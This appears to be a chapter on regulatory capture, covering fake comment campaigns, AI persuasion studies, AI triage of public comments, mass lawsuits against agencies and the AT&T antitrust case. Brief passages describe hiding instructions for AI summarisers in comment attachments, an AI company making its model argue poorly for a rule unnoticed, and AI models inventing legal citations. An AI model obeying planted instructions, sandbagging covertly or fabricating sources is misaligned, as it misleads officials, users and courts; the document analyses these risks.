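Companies that fail to persuade Congress can still try to persuade the agencies that carry out its laws. Agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) write the detailed rules, and they must let the public comment before most of those rules take effect. Anyone can comment, even a firm with no lobbyist or friend in office. AI makes it cheap to write thousands of different comments, and recent experiments suggest that it can also argue better than people who are very good at it.

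### What an agency has to answer

Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency publishes a proposed rule, invites "data, views, or arguments" from the public, and considers them before issuing the final rule with an explanation. According to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), by the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, officials must read and analyse the comments they receive and consider the "relevant matter presented".

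Agencies don't have to reply to every public comment. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court wrote that an agency must respond to significant comments. Lower courts treat a comment as significant if, were it true, it would give the agency a reason to change the rule. For example, if an agency proposes a limit on a chemical, ten thousand people might write that they oppose the limit, and one engineer might write that no instrument on sale can measure such a small amount. The agency can answer the ten thousand in a paragraph, but if it ignores the engineer, a court may strike the rule down.

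Federal law does not treat comments as votes, but officials may still take a large number of letters as a sign of what the public wants, especially if they have to stand for election.

### The net-neutrality comments of 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and internet companies, proposed to repeal its net-neutrality rules. The rules barred internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster service. The FCC received more than 22 million comments. The New York attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, according to Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*.

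Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments, at about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies claimed that the people on their lists had agreed to take part, but they had copied the names and addresses from records they already held. One used information stolen in a data breach.

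Fake comments supported net neutrality too. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators could not trace another 1.6 million. The two sides had similar totals, with about 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal and 9.3 million against it.

According to its internal documents, the industry campaign aimed to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires evidence of intent, and investigators rarely find any this explicit. But the test also requires the campaign to have plausibly caused the decision. Pai had voted against the rules as a commissioner in 2015, so he didn't need persuading, though he may have welcomed the cover. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed in 2021 to pay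 $4.4 million in penalties, and three more companies settled in 2023 for $615,000.

In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld most of the FCC's repeal of net neutrality rules but told the agency to reconsider a few matters, including the repeal's effect on public safety, which it had not properly addressed. Local governments, including Santa Clara County in California, had raised that issue in their comments, which caused the FCC more legal trouble than the millions of fake comments did.

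None of this required AI. Copied text is fairly easy to handle because software can group identical letters and an official can read one of each, as ACUS recommends. If a language model words every letter differently, officials can't use this shortcut.

### The air-quality rules in Southern California

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for about 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered two rules that would have put a fee on new gas appliances, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. The district estimated that the rules would prevent about 2,500 premature deaths and more than 10,000 new asthma cases over 26 years.

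More than 20,000 emails against the rules came through CiviClick, a Washington company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026). Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, ran the campaign. He is a partner at California Strategies, a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the owner of the Southern California Gas Company, which publicly opposed the rules. Klink did not answer the newspaper's questions about who had paid for the campaign.

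It is doubtful whether AI wrote the emails. The trade publication GovTech reprinted the first version of the story under the headline *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, although the reporters did not know how CiviClick had used AI. After publication, CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, told the newspaper that AI had not written the letters in this campaign, though clients were using it to write letters in other campaigns. He would not explain how the company had produced the letters or found the senders, citing confidentiality. He had earlier told a trade magazine that the company had contacted more than half a million people from its database. If so, about 4 percent responded, which is believable for an ordinary campaign.

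The district's cybersecurity team wrote to a small number of the senders to ask whether the comments were theirs. Five replied, of whom two confirmed that they had sent a message and three knew nothing about it. Clevinger suggested that those three had forgotten. The district rightly decided that five replies were too few to draw a conclusion. Even if the five had been a random sample, three denials would be consistent with a true share of false comments anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't random, because people who discover a comment they never wrote have more reason to reply. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) nevertheless describes the whole flood as fake.

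The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, then voted 7 to 4 to send them back to a committee (CalMatters, 2025). People inside the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the decision, since a typical proposal attracts no more than a handful of comments. Klink claimed that the emails had made "a massive difference in turning the tide" (Wilkins, *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*), but he sells such campaigns and was speaking in a sponsored interview.

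The board had many other reasons to vote no. The region's top federal prosecutor had threatened to sue if it adopted the rules. Klink counted almost 40 local governments among the opponents, and some of the board's members are local politicians. Members cited the cost to property owners and manufacturers and the strain on the electricity grid (Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances*). If one member had switched sides, the rules would still have failed on a 6–6 tie, so the emails decided the outcome only if they swayed at least two members, which nobody has shown.

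Two board members from Orange County credited the public for the result in a county press release, *The People finally win with latest AQMD ruling* (2025), which claims that more than 250 people spoke out against the rules. The newspaper reported that about 250 people took part in the meeting and that some of them supported the rules. Politicians can evidently misjudge public opinion even when everyone at the meeting is a real person. A random survey of 1,000 residents would have measured opinion to within about 3 percentage points.

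A second case, in the San Francisco Bay Area, involves fewer letters but better evidence of forgery. The regional air district was planning to phase out gas water heaters in 2.8 million homes. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent the district at least 85 letters on behalf of the Bay Area Council, a business group. Ten residents denied sending letters that carried their names. The letters asked for more study of the costs, and in spring 2026 the district's staff recommended a one-year delay. Chevron, which owns a refinery in the area and belongs to the council, gave the group about $150,000 during the quarter in which the council campaigned against the rules. The council did not answer Green's questions about what the money was for.

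An official could read all 85 letters in a morning, and they may have had more influence than 20,000 letters near an election would, because they looked like the ordinary worries of local homeowners. Staff can check whether letters are genuine by telephoning the senders, but this is practical only when there are so few.

### What moves agencies

Researchers disagree about how much comments influence agencies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the earlier work. The first studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than other commenters. Later studies, with more data, found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have a disproportionate effect on final rules. Research on mass campaigns, however, finds that they have hardly any measurable influence. The results may differ because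 the studies count different things. An agency learns that a problem affects many organisations when 50 of them separately raise the same objection, but it learns little from 50,000 copies of one letter.

The 115 former EPA regulators who answered a survey said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. That isn't conclusive, since few regulators would admit to being swayed by the number of letters. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of the comments agencies cited led to no change in the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups and then rejected them. Love concludes that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect a rule in court. A company may therefore see its comment discussed at length in a final rule without having influenced the rule.

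Tran and colleagues also collected 13,698 comments on AI policy, submitted in response to 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They kept 2,664 after removing short letters, duplicates and mass campaigns, then used AI models to identify the sources each comment cited. They expected that if companies were trying to capture regulators through superior information, the companies' comments would show it.

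In comments of equal length, universities, governments, trade associations and campaign groups cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites. Businesses did not cite their own work more often than others did, although 38 organisations of several kinds accounted for more than half of all self-citations.

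Citations are an imperfect measure of an information advantage, though. A company that writes "our tests show this requirement would cost $40 million" may have information that no university can check, and it doesn't need to cite a source. Companies can also leave the legal argument to their trade associations, which cited legal sources more than three times as often as businesses did. Campaign groups can cite many kinds of source that all support their own side, so variety alone doesn't justify Tran and colleagues' description of them as honest brokers. The study also can't show whether any comment changed a regulator's mind, because many of the proposals have not yet led to rules.

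The results still suggest that a firm run by AI could improve on what companies do now. AI can find and cite research cheaply, and former regulators claim to value cited research. The public would benefit if the citations were accurate and fairly chosen.

### AI against expert persuaders

Comments influence agencies mostly by giving reasons, and researchers have tested how well AI does this in conversation. The largest comparison with skilled people is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers, mostly at Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, registered their main analyses in advance.

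In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either a person or an AI model for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were not told which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders could earn bonuses of up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them.

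| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching against the AI | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

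The debaters had averaged 54 words a message and taken about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers then limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters vanished. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the limited version made about 12. Across all groups, more claims went with more persuasion. This is a correlation between group averages, but together with the effect of the limits, it is good evidence that the AI won by supplying more information.

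The information didn't have to be true to persuade people. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect their partner of making things up.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to one of 18 professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was more than three times as large, though the sum at stake was small.

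Most of these effects faded. When the researchers surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months.

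### Whether this would work on officials

None of the participants was deciding a case. An official who works on a rule knows the subject, hears from opponents as well as supporters, and has months to think. The AI's lead over human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about an issue (5.4 points) than among those who knew relatively little (7 points). Extrapolating from a well-informed member of the public to a specialist is risky, but the small difference gives no reason to think that specialists are immune.

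The length of rulemaking probably protects officials better. A federal rule often takes more than a year, long enough for most of the effect of one conversation to wear off. But a company can talk to officials again, and Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. A written comment is also less persuasive than a chat because it cannot respond to the reader's doubts.

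The duty to give reasons on a public record should also help, because an official who comes to believe something false has to write it down, where the other side can attack it and a court can ask for the evidence. But Love's findings suggest that agencies sometimes assemble reasons to defend a choice they have already made. If so, the record shows whether a decision can be defended but not how the official reached it.

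American courts also review a new rule, or the repeal of an old one, much more strictly than a refusal to make a rule. A company that only wants an agency to do nothing, as the opponents of the gas-appliance fees did, therefore has little need to worry about the record. Agencies can also usually drop an enforcement case without explaining themselves to a court. A firm that practises corrosive capture would gain most where officials have to give the fewest reasons for their decisions.

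A company could also use AI to persuade the public instead of officials. Suppose its AI talks to 500,000 residents about a proposed fee and 6 percent of them write to the agency, compared with 4 percent after an ordinary campaign. The agency receives 30,000 letters instead of 20,000, and all of them are genuine, so checking the senders' identities would find nothing wrong. This example assumes that changing people's opinions makes them act, which is uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour could be unrelated, and in which conversations full of facts did less to prompt political action.

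Opponents could use the same technology, and a small environmental group might gain more from a free expert advocate than a company that already employs dozens. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that the companies that build the models could decide which positions the models argue for. An AI company facing a new rule could in principle make its model argue poorly for that rule without users noticing.

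### Reading 20,000 comments

A flood of comments can burden an agency even if it persuades nobody. Suppose 20,000 comments arrive, all worded differently, and an official needs 15 minutes to read each one. That takes 5,000 hours, or about 2.4 years of one person's work. Split among five people, the work could delay the rule by about six months, which helps a company that opposes it. At the 50 cents per comment that the broadband industry paid in 2017, the sender would spend $10,000. If an hour of staff time costs $50, the agency would spend $250,000.

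AI can do much of the sorting. If it summarises each comment and an official checks the summary in one minute, the job takes about 333 hours, or less than two weeks for the same five people.

Triage can miss the engineer's letter. Tran and colleagues tested a similar task, using a cheap AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to find the citations in comments. It found about 90 percent of the sentences that contained a citation, and about 82 percent of the sentences it flagged did contain one. Suppose triage finds significant points equally well, and 200 of the 20,000 comments contain one. It finds 180 of them and flags about 220 comments in all, which officials can read properly in 55 hours. But it misses 20, and a court might ask about any of them.

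Reading 1,000 of the unflagged comments by hand would take officials 250 hours, and they should expect to find one of the missing 20. About a third of the time they would find none and might conclude that the triage had worked perfectly.

Newer models make fewer mistakes, but they may leave more work for people than the example allows. Tran and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5 the 2,714 citations that simpler methods could not classify. They checked a sample of the answers it was most confident about, and 620 of 623 were right. But those answers covered only half the citations, and the researchers had to classify the rest by hand.

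The errors are also unlikely to be random. A model that sorts comments into the categories officials expect will do worst with an objection they didn't anticipate, which is the kind an agency most needs to see. Filtering by length can also discard useful comments, since the engineer could have made the point about the instrument in two sentences. Tran and colleagues dropped comments of under two pages because short letters seldom contain much. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it removed about three-quarters of the total, most of them from individuals.

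A company that knows software reads the comments first can also write for the software. It could revise its drafts until a similar model ranked them as important, or hide instructions to the model in an attachment. Officials who relied on the summaries would then see what the company wanted them to see, much as Washington Mutual's examiners relied on the bank's own list of its failings.

Former federal officials have warned that judges could overturn rules that agencies wrote with the help of AI, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). An agency can reduce this risk by keeping a record of what the software flagged and what a person read, but keeping the record uses up some of the time the software saved.

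Triage doesn't help with a smaller number of good comments, because the agency has to answer them as well as find them. If a company submits 200 technical objections under its own name, each with data and sources, and each takes an expert two days to answer, the agency needs 3,200 hours, or about a year and a half of one expert's work. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner uses the term "information capture" for the advantage this gives the side that can afford to produce the most technical material. The cost of paying experts to write such material has limited how much companies send. An AI-run firm could produce it for very little money, with no false names and possibly no false statements.

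## Lawsuits in bulk: Scientology against the tax authority, and AI-drafted filings

A company that dislikes an agency's decision can sue the agency, whose lawyers must respond however weak the case is. In the best-known large-scale example of this tactic, the Church of Scientology and its members sued the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, for decades. In 1993 the IRS granted the church the tax exemption it had refused for about 25 years.

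### How Scientology lost and regained its exemption

L. Ron Hubbard founded Scientology in the 1950s. Its main income comes from fees for counselling sessions called auditing. The IRS recognised its main church, in California, as tax-exempt in 1957 but withdrew the exemption in 1967, arguing that the church was a business run for Hubbard's benefit. The church ignored the decision and withheld its taxes. Courts mostly agreed with the IRS. In 1984 the Tax Court found that the church had "made a business out of selling religion", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tax-Free Status OKd for Church of Scientology*.

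In the 1970s Scientologists broke into government offices and bugged an IRS conference room, and 11 of them, including Hubbard's wife, went to prison. The church later relied on pressure that seems to have been legal, which Douglas Frantz of The New York Times described in March 1997 after more than 30 interviews. The church's lawyers hired private investigators, one of whom said he had looked for IRS officials who drank too much or had affairs, and for housing code violations in buildings that three officials owned. The church also paid for a group of IRS whistle-blowers, whose evidence helped bring about congressional hearings in 1989. It sued the IRS as well. Hubbard had once written that the purpose of a lawsuit was "to harass and discourage rather than win".

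Counts of the suits differ. The Seattle Times' *Scientologists' Deal With IRS* (1997) gives more than 2,000, and another press report from that month, *Scientology paid government $12.5 million under terms of agreement*, gives 2,200 by the church and its members together. But Frantz found that they had a little over 50 suits pending at one time, and the Los Angeles Times wrote that the settlement resolved dozens of federal cases. The larger figures probably cover every suit filed over the years, including those members brought over their own tax bills.

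In October 1991 David Miscavige, the church's leader, and a colleague walked into IRS headquarters without an appointment, by the church's account, and got a meeting with the commissioner, Fred Goldberg. They offered to end the suits in exchange for the exemptions. Goldberg set up a five-member committee to negotiate, bypassing the division that normally handled exemptions. Its chairman could recall only one similar committee in his 30 years at the agency. After the committee reached a deal, he told the two analysts reviewing the church's new applications not to consider any matters of substance.

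The IRS and the church signed the *Closing Agreement On Final Determination Covering Specific Matters* on 1 October 1993. The IRS kept the terms secret until The Wall Street Journal obtained a copy in 1997. The church paid $12.5 million, and both sides dropped their lawsuits for good. The IRS closed its audits, cancelled unpaid tax assessments and promised not to examine any year before 1993. It recognised about 150 Scientology organisations as exempt. The church accepted yearly reporting for a transition period and penalties of up to $50 million if it misused its money.

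The church's lawyer, Monique Yingling, said the IRS's claims might once have reached $1 billion. If so, the church paid 1.25 percent of that amount. Her estimate comes from the winning side, and nobody has published the IRS's own figure.

### Whether the lawsuits caused the decision

The IRS and the church both deny that the suits mattered. IRS (1997) stated that the agency had relied on "voluminous information" about the church's finances and operations. The Church of Scientology's *Those Who Oppose Scientology* describes a file twelve feet long, the largest for any exempt organisation, and an examination under three commissioners. A senior IRS official told Frantz the agency was satisfied that the church had expelled the people behind the break-ins, that it spent its money on exempt purposes, and that nobody was getting rich from it now that Hubbard was dead. The official conceded that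 the dispute had taken up a lot of resources.

This explanation is credible for the exemption itself. Hubbard's enrichment had been the IRS's main objection, and he died in 1986. Goldberg left the IRS in January 1992, so he didn't make the final decision. A federal court in Boston had also criticised the IRS in 1990 for abusive practices in seeking church records, so some of the church's complaints were justified.

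This explanation fits other facts less well. Yingling told Frantz that the church had changed nothing about its operations, and in June 1992, during the negotiations, a federal court upheld the IRS's refusal to exempt one of the church's main organisations. The hardest concession to explain is the one that let members deduct auditing fees from their taxable income as donations, which the IRS had long refused to allow. Three of the seven appeals courts that had considered the question by 1988 disagreed with the IRS, according to an IRS training text, but in 1989 the Supreme Court ruled in its favour. Hubbard's death can't explain why the IRS allowed the deduction four years later. The agreement does mention a duty to treat all religions' fixed donations alike, which was the church's argument, but the IRS had only recently won in court without conceding it.

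Robert Fink, a tax lawyer who read the agreement for Elizabeth MacDonald of The Wall Street Journal, concluded that the IRS had wanted "to buy peace". The church's magazine boasted in 1994 that its attack on the IRS had been "impinging on their resources in a major way". But Fink had not taken part in the talks, and the magazine was addressing members who had paid for the campaign.

By Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, the church's intent is unusually well documented, and several courts had stated what the law required. The evidence for causation is again weak. The agreement ended the suits, so they very probably helped persuade the IRS to negotiate, but no document shows that the IRS would have refused the exemption if nobody had sued. The effect of the suits also can't be separated from that of the private investigators and the hearings, which put pressure on the same officials at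 the same time.

### Why cheap suits wear down an agency

The government has 60 days to answer a complaint in federal court and risks losing by default if it doesn't. A firm that sues therefore decides how government lawyers spend part of their time. Those lawyers are often the same ones who would otherwise bring cases against the firm or check that a new rule is lawful.

Suppose an agency has 20 lawyers who can each finish 10 suits a year, and it normally faces 150 suits a year. If a firm files 100 more each year, the agency's backlog grows by 50 a year. If a lawyer costs $200,000 a year, defending the firm's 100 suits costs the agency $2 million. A firm that pays its own lawyers at the same rate also spends $2 million, so this used to be a tactic for rich and determined litigants such as Scientology, which was taking in about $300 million a year in the early 1990s. If AI drafts the complaints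 and a lawyer checks each one for $500, the firm spends $50,000 on checking and $40,500 on filing fees, less than a twentieth of what the agency spends.

Lawsuits raise E, the cost of enforcing, in the enforcement condition. With H at 10, L at 100 and p at 0.05, officials enforce as long as E is below 5. A firm that can raise E from 1 to 5 by suing escapes the rule, even if it wins no cases and nobody needs it.

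Delay helps a firm most when the rule doesn't apply in the meantime. A federal rule usually stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, so a suit over an existing rule may gain the firm nothing until the firm wins. A suit against a fine can benefit the firm at once, as Meta's and TikTok's appeals in Ireland have.

All this assumes that the suits take real work. If judges dismissed 90 of the 100 at the first motion, and each of those took a tenth of the usual work, the 100 suits would take as much work as 19 ordinary ones. The agency could handle them without hiring anyone.

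### Loper Bright and Corner Post

Two Supreme Court rulings from the summer of 2024 made it easier to sue federal agencies with some hope of winning. *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* began with herring fishers who objected to paying for government observers on their boats. For 40 years, under the Chevron doctrine, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear law if the reading was reasonable. The Court ended this, so judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, and an agency has to persuade them that its reading is the best one.

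*Corner Post v. Board of Governors* changed when the time limit for challenging a federal rule begins. Plaintiffs have six years, and most courts had counted from the day the agency issued the rule. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018, sued in 2021 over a 2011 Federal Reserve rule on debit-card fees. The Court held that the six years begin when the rule first harms the plaintiff, so a new company can challenge rules that are decades old. The case returned to the trial court, where Corner Post won in August 2025, though the judge left the rule in place during the appeal.

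The first ruling improves a plaintiff's chance of winning, and the second increases the number of possible plaintiffs and of rules they can challenge. If ten plaintiffs each had an independent 10 percent chance of overturning a rule, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 65 percent. Real chances aren't independent, because judges read each other's decisions, but an agency still has to win every case, since a single loss may remove the rule for everyone. A firm run by AI could search every old regulation for weak points at little cost and set up a subsidiary, newly harmed by the rule, to bring the case.

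Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who dissented in *Corner Post*, predicted a "tsunami of lawsuits". Some protections remain, since the Court said in *Loper Bright* that earlier decisions based on the old doctrine of deference still stand, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion. The loss of deference also affects lenient agencies, so if a captured regulator reads a law in the industry's favour, campaigners can now ask a judge to read it afresh.

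### What AI has done to the courts so far

The best evidence on AI-drafted filings concerns people who sue without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.9 percent afterwards. Their average number of cases per quarter rose from 4,152 to 6,423, while cases brought by lawyers fell slightly. The rise kept accelerating, as one would expect if people were gradually learning to use a new tool, but the study cannot prove that AI caused it.

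A separate study by Anand Shah of MIT and Joshua Levy of the University of Southern California found almost the same share, 16.8 percent, for the 2025 fiscal year. The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare* reports that they also ran 1,600 complaints through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18 percent of those from early 2026. AI use may be more common in state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports a Stanford finding that over a third of this year's civil suits in two California counties, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use.

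Cohen-Sasson compared complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. The AI-looking complaints cited more law but won no more often, and courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, against 53.6 percent of the others. People with weak cases may be more likely to use a chatbot, so this doesn't show that AI made any particular complaint worse. A flood of suits could also strain an agency even if courts dismissed most of them. If courts dismissed 61 of the 100 suits in the earlier example after a tenth of the usual work, the agency's load would still reach about 195 suits, just under its limit of 200.

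Most of the extra work comes after the complaint. Shah and Levy found that the number of documents and orders in these cases during their first 180 days was 158 percent above its pre-AI average. A judge in Washington State said in Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* that people who used to file one or two motions "can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". Opposing lawyers said in Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* that their clients' bills had risen from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. Yet the average case was not taking measurably longer.

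One group of suits did target an agency in bulk, in Vermont, where cases filed without lawyers rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Almost all the new ones asked the court to make the immigration agency decide a stalled application for a green card or citizenship. Online guides recommended Vermont because its court was supposed to be fast, and suggested drafting the petition with Microsoft's free AI assistant. Nobody organised these applicants, and many had probably waited far too long, but their suits show that about a thousand strangers can sue one agency in one small court with the help of a shared template.

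### Invented citations and sanctions

AI models sometimes cite court decisions that don't exist. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions that address such material. It held about 712 cases worldwide in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill AI (2026), a legal technology company. The true number of false citations must be higher, since the database includes only those that someone noticed and a judge mentioned.

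UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) attributes about 40 percent of the American cases to lawyers. A Stanford CIS analysis of 114 lawyers' cases found that about 90 percent of the firms involved were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. Large companies and agencies seldom use such firms, so their filings probably contain fewer fabrications, or their lawyers catch them first.

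Penalties for lawyers have become heavy. In early 2026 one lawyer in Oregon faced $109,700 in sanctions and costs, and a federal appeals court imposed a $30,000 fine, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave*. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports that another court ordered a lawyer to pay the other side more than $55,000 and recommended that the Alabama bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. By contrast, Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York's judges were not imposing large fines on people who represented themselves.

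### AI companies' suits against state laws

AI companies have so far sued states in the traditional way, by bringing a few cases with good lawyers. X, the social network that Elon Musk's company xAI bought in March 2025, challenged a California law that made large platforms remove or label deceptive election videos. A federal judge struck the law down in August 2025 because it conflicted with the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

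xAI has sued in its own name too. In December 2025 it challenged a California law that makes AI developers publish a summary of their training data, arguing that this would reveal trade secrets. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. In April xAI sued Colorado over its law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case on its side. The next month Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a milder one, before any court had decided whether the original was valid.

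As in the Scientology case, the evidence from Colorado doesn't show how much litigation contributed to the outcome, though it looks like a success. Legislators had already postponed the law once, and Governor Jared Polis had expressed doubts about it when he signed it in 2024, so the suit may only have hurried them. Neither *Loper Bright* nor *Corner Post* helps challenges to state laws like Colorado's, since both concern federal agencies. Anthropic's suits against the Pentagon did challenge a federal agency, but over the company's own exclusion from contracts.

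### What limits the method

Companies can't represent themselves in federal court. A licensed lawyer must sign each filing and is personally responsible for its contents, so an AI-run firm filing 1,000 suits would need human lawyers willing to risk their careers. This is probably the strongest limit, though a firm could get around it by helping individuals to sue in their own names. The IRS evidently worried about this in 1993, because its agreement with Scientology covered members' suits as well as the church's, and barred Scientology organisations from helping anyone else to sue over past conduct.

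A plaintiff must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the court can remedy. This stops a firm from challenging rules that don't affect it, but it does little to limit suits over government records, because anyone may request records and sue if the agency refuses. Scientologists brought many such suits. Filing fees would hardly deter a company, since 1,000 suits at $405 each would cost $405,000.

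Judges can restrict vexatious litigants, people who keep filing baseless suits. After a Minnesota man returned to court with 50 AI-assisted documents, the chief federal judge there ordered staff to shred anything further he sent, according to Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. By late 2026, California had added more than twice as many names to its list of vexatious litigants as in all of 2022, Law360 reported. Courts issue these orders after the damage is done, and each applies to a particular litigant, so stopping a firm with many subsidiaries could be slow. Sanctions can also come late. In 1996, three years after the IRS had settled with Scientology, a federal appeals court penalised the church $2.9 million for its conduct in another case.

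Consolidation works better against large numbers of suits. An IRS training text explains that when members of Scientology sued over their deductions, the Tax Court tried three of the cases together, and several other members agreed to accept the result. A single trial can thus resolve a thousand suits that raise the same question. A firm could avoid this by basing each suit on different facts, which AI would make cheaper, but it would then need a different grievance for each suit.

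Agencies can also use AI to draft. If it halved the work of answering a suit, the 20 lawyers in the example could finish 400 a year and would have no backlog. They would still have to check every citation, and a government lawyer who cited an invented case would face the same penalties as anyone else. Faster drafting on both sides would also give judges more to read, and an agency can't hire more judges. If the courts slowed down as a result, a firm contesting a fine would keep its money longer even if the agency answered every suit on time.

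## The Bell telephone system and Ant Group: essential firms that states restrained

Governments can use lawsuits too, even against a company they need. In 1974 the American Justice Department sued to break up the Bell System, the national telephone monopoly. It eventually succeeded, although the Pentagon asked it to drop the case. China has relied mostly on political command to restrain the online retailer Alibaba and Ant Group, which runs the payment app Alipay. Each company has hundreds of millions of users.

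### The Pentagon's telephone company

The American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T) headed the Bell System. It controlled 22 local telephone companies, the main long-distance network, the manufacturer Western Electric and the research centre Bell Laboratories. In 1982 it had more than a million employees and revenue of over $65 billion, equal to about 2 percent of the American economy (Bolling, 1983, *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust*). Regulators controlled its prices, and in return it faced little competition.

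Bolling, an army colonel who managed military communications, estimated that about 85 percent of the armed forces' strategic communications ran over AT&T's facilities. AT&T designed the circuits and restored service when one failed, even if another company had supplied part of the line. It was sometimes the only bidder for a contract. No competitor had a comparable network, so AT&T's L in the enforcement condition was very high.

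AT&T's civilian regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), struggled to oversee it. Thomas Kauper, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division from 1972 to 1976, recalls in *The AT&T Case* (Kauper, 2009) that FCC commissioners and staff privately called the company "unregulatable" and told him that only its employees fully understood it.

AT&T had already used the military's dependence on it to escape a break-up. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to make it sell Western Electric. In 1953 the defence secretary, Charles Wilson, wrote to the attorney general, Herbert Brownell, that the sale would be "contrary to the vital interests of the Nation". Harold Greene (1982), the judge in the later case, recounted in *United States v. American Telephone & Telegraph Co* that AT&T had drafted the letter. According to AT&T's general counsel, Brownell told him at a West Virginia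 resort that "a way ought to be found to get rid of the case". The government settled in 1956. AT&T kept Western Electric and agreed to license its patents and stay out of unregulated businesses, which kept it from selling computers.

### The suit the Pentagon opposed

Kauper's division sued again on 20 November 1974, accusing AT&T of using its local lines to shut out competitors. MCI, for example, carried calls between cities by microwave, but each call had to begin and end on a local telephone line, and AT&T owned most of those. By refusing to connect MCI, AT&T could stop customers from switching without offering them a better price. The department also accused AT&T of obstructing people who wanted to attach other companies' equipment to its network.

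The trial began in January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. The outgoing antitrust chief had nearly agreed to a settlement in which AT&T would sell three local companies and 40 percent of Western Electric. His successor, the law professor William Baxter, rejected it and demanded that AT&T give up all its local companies.

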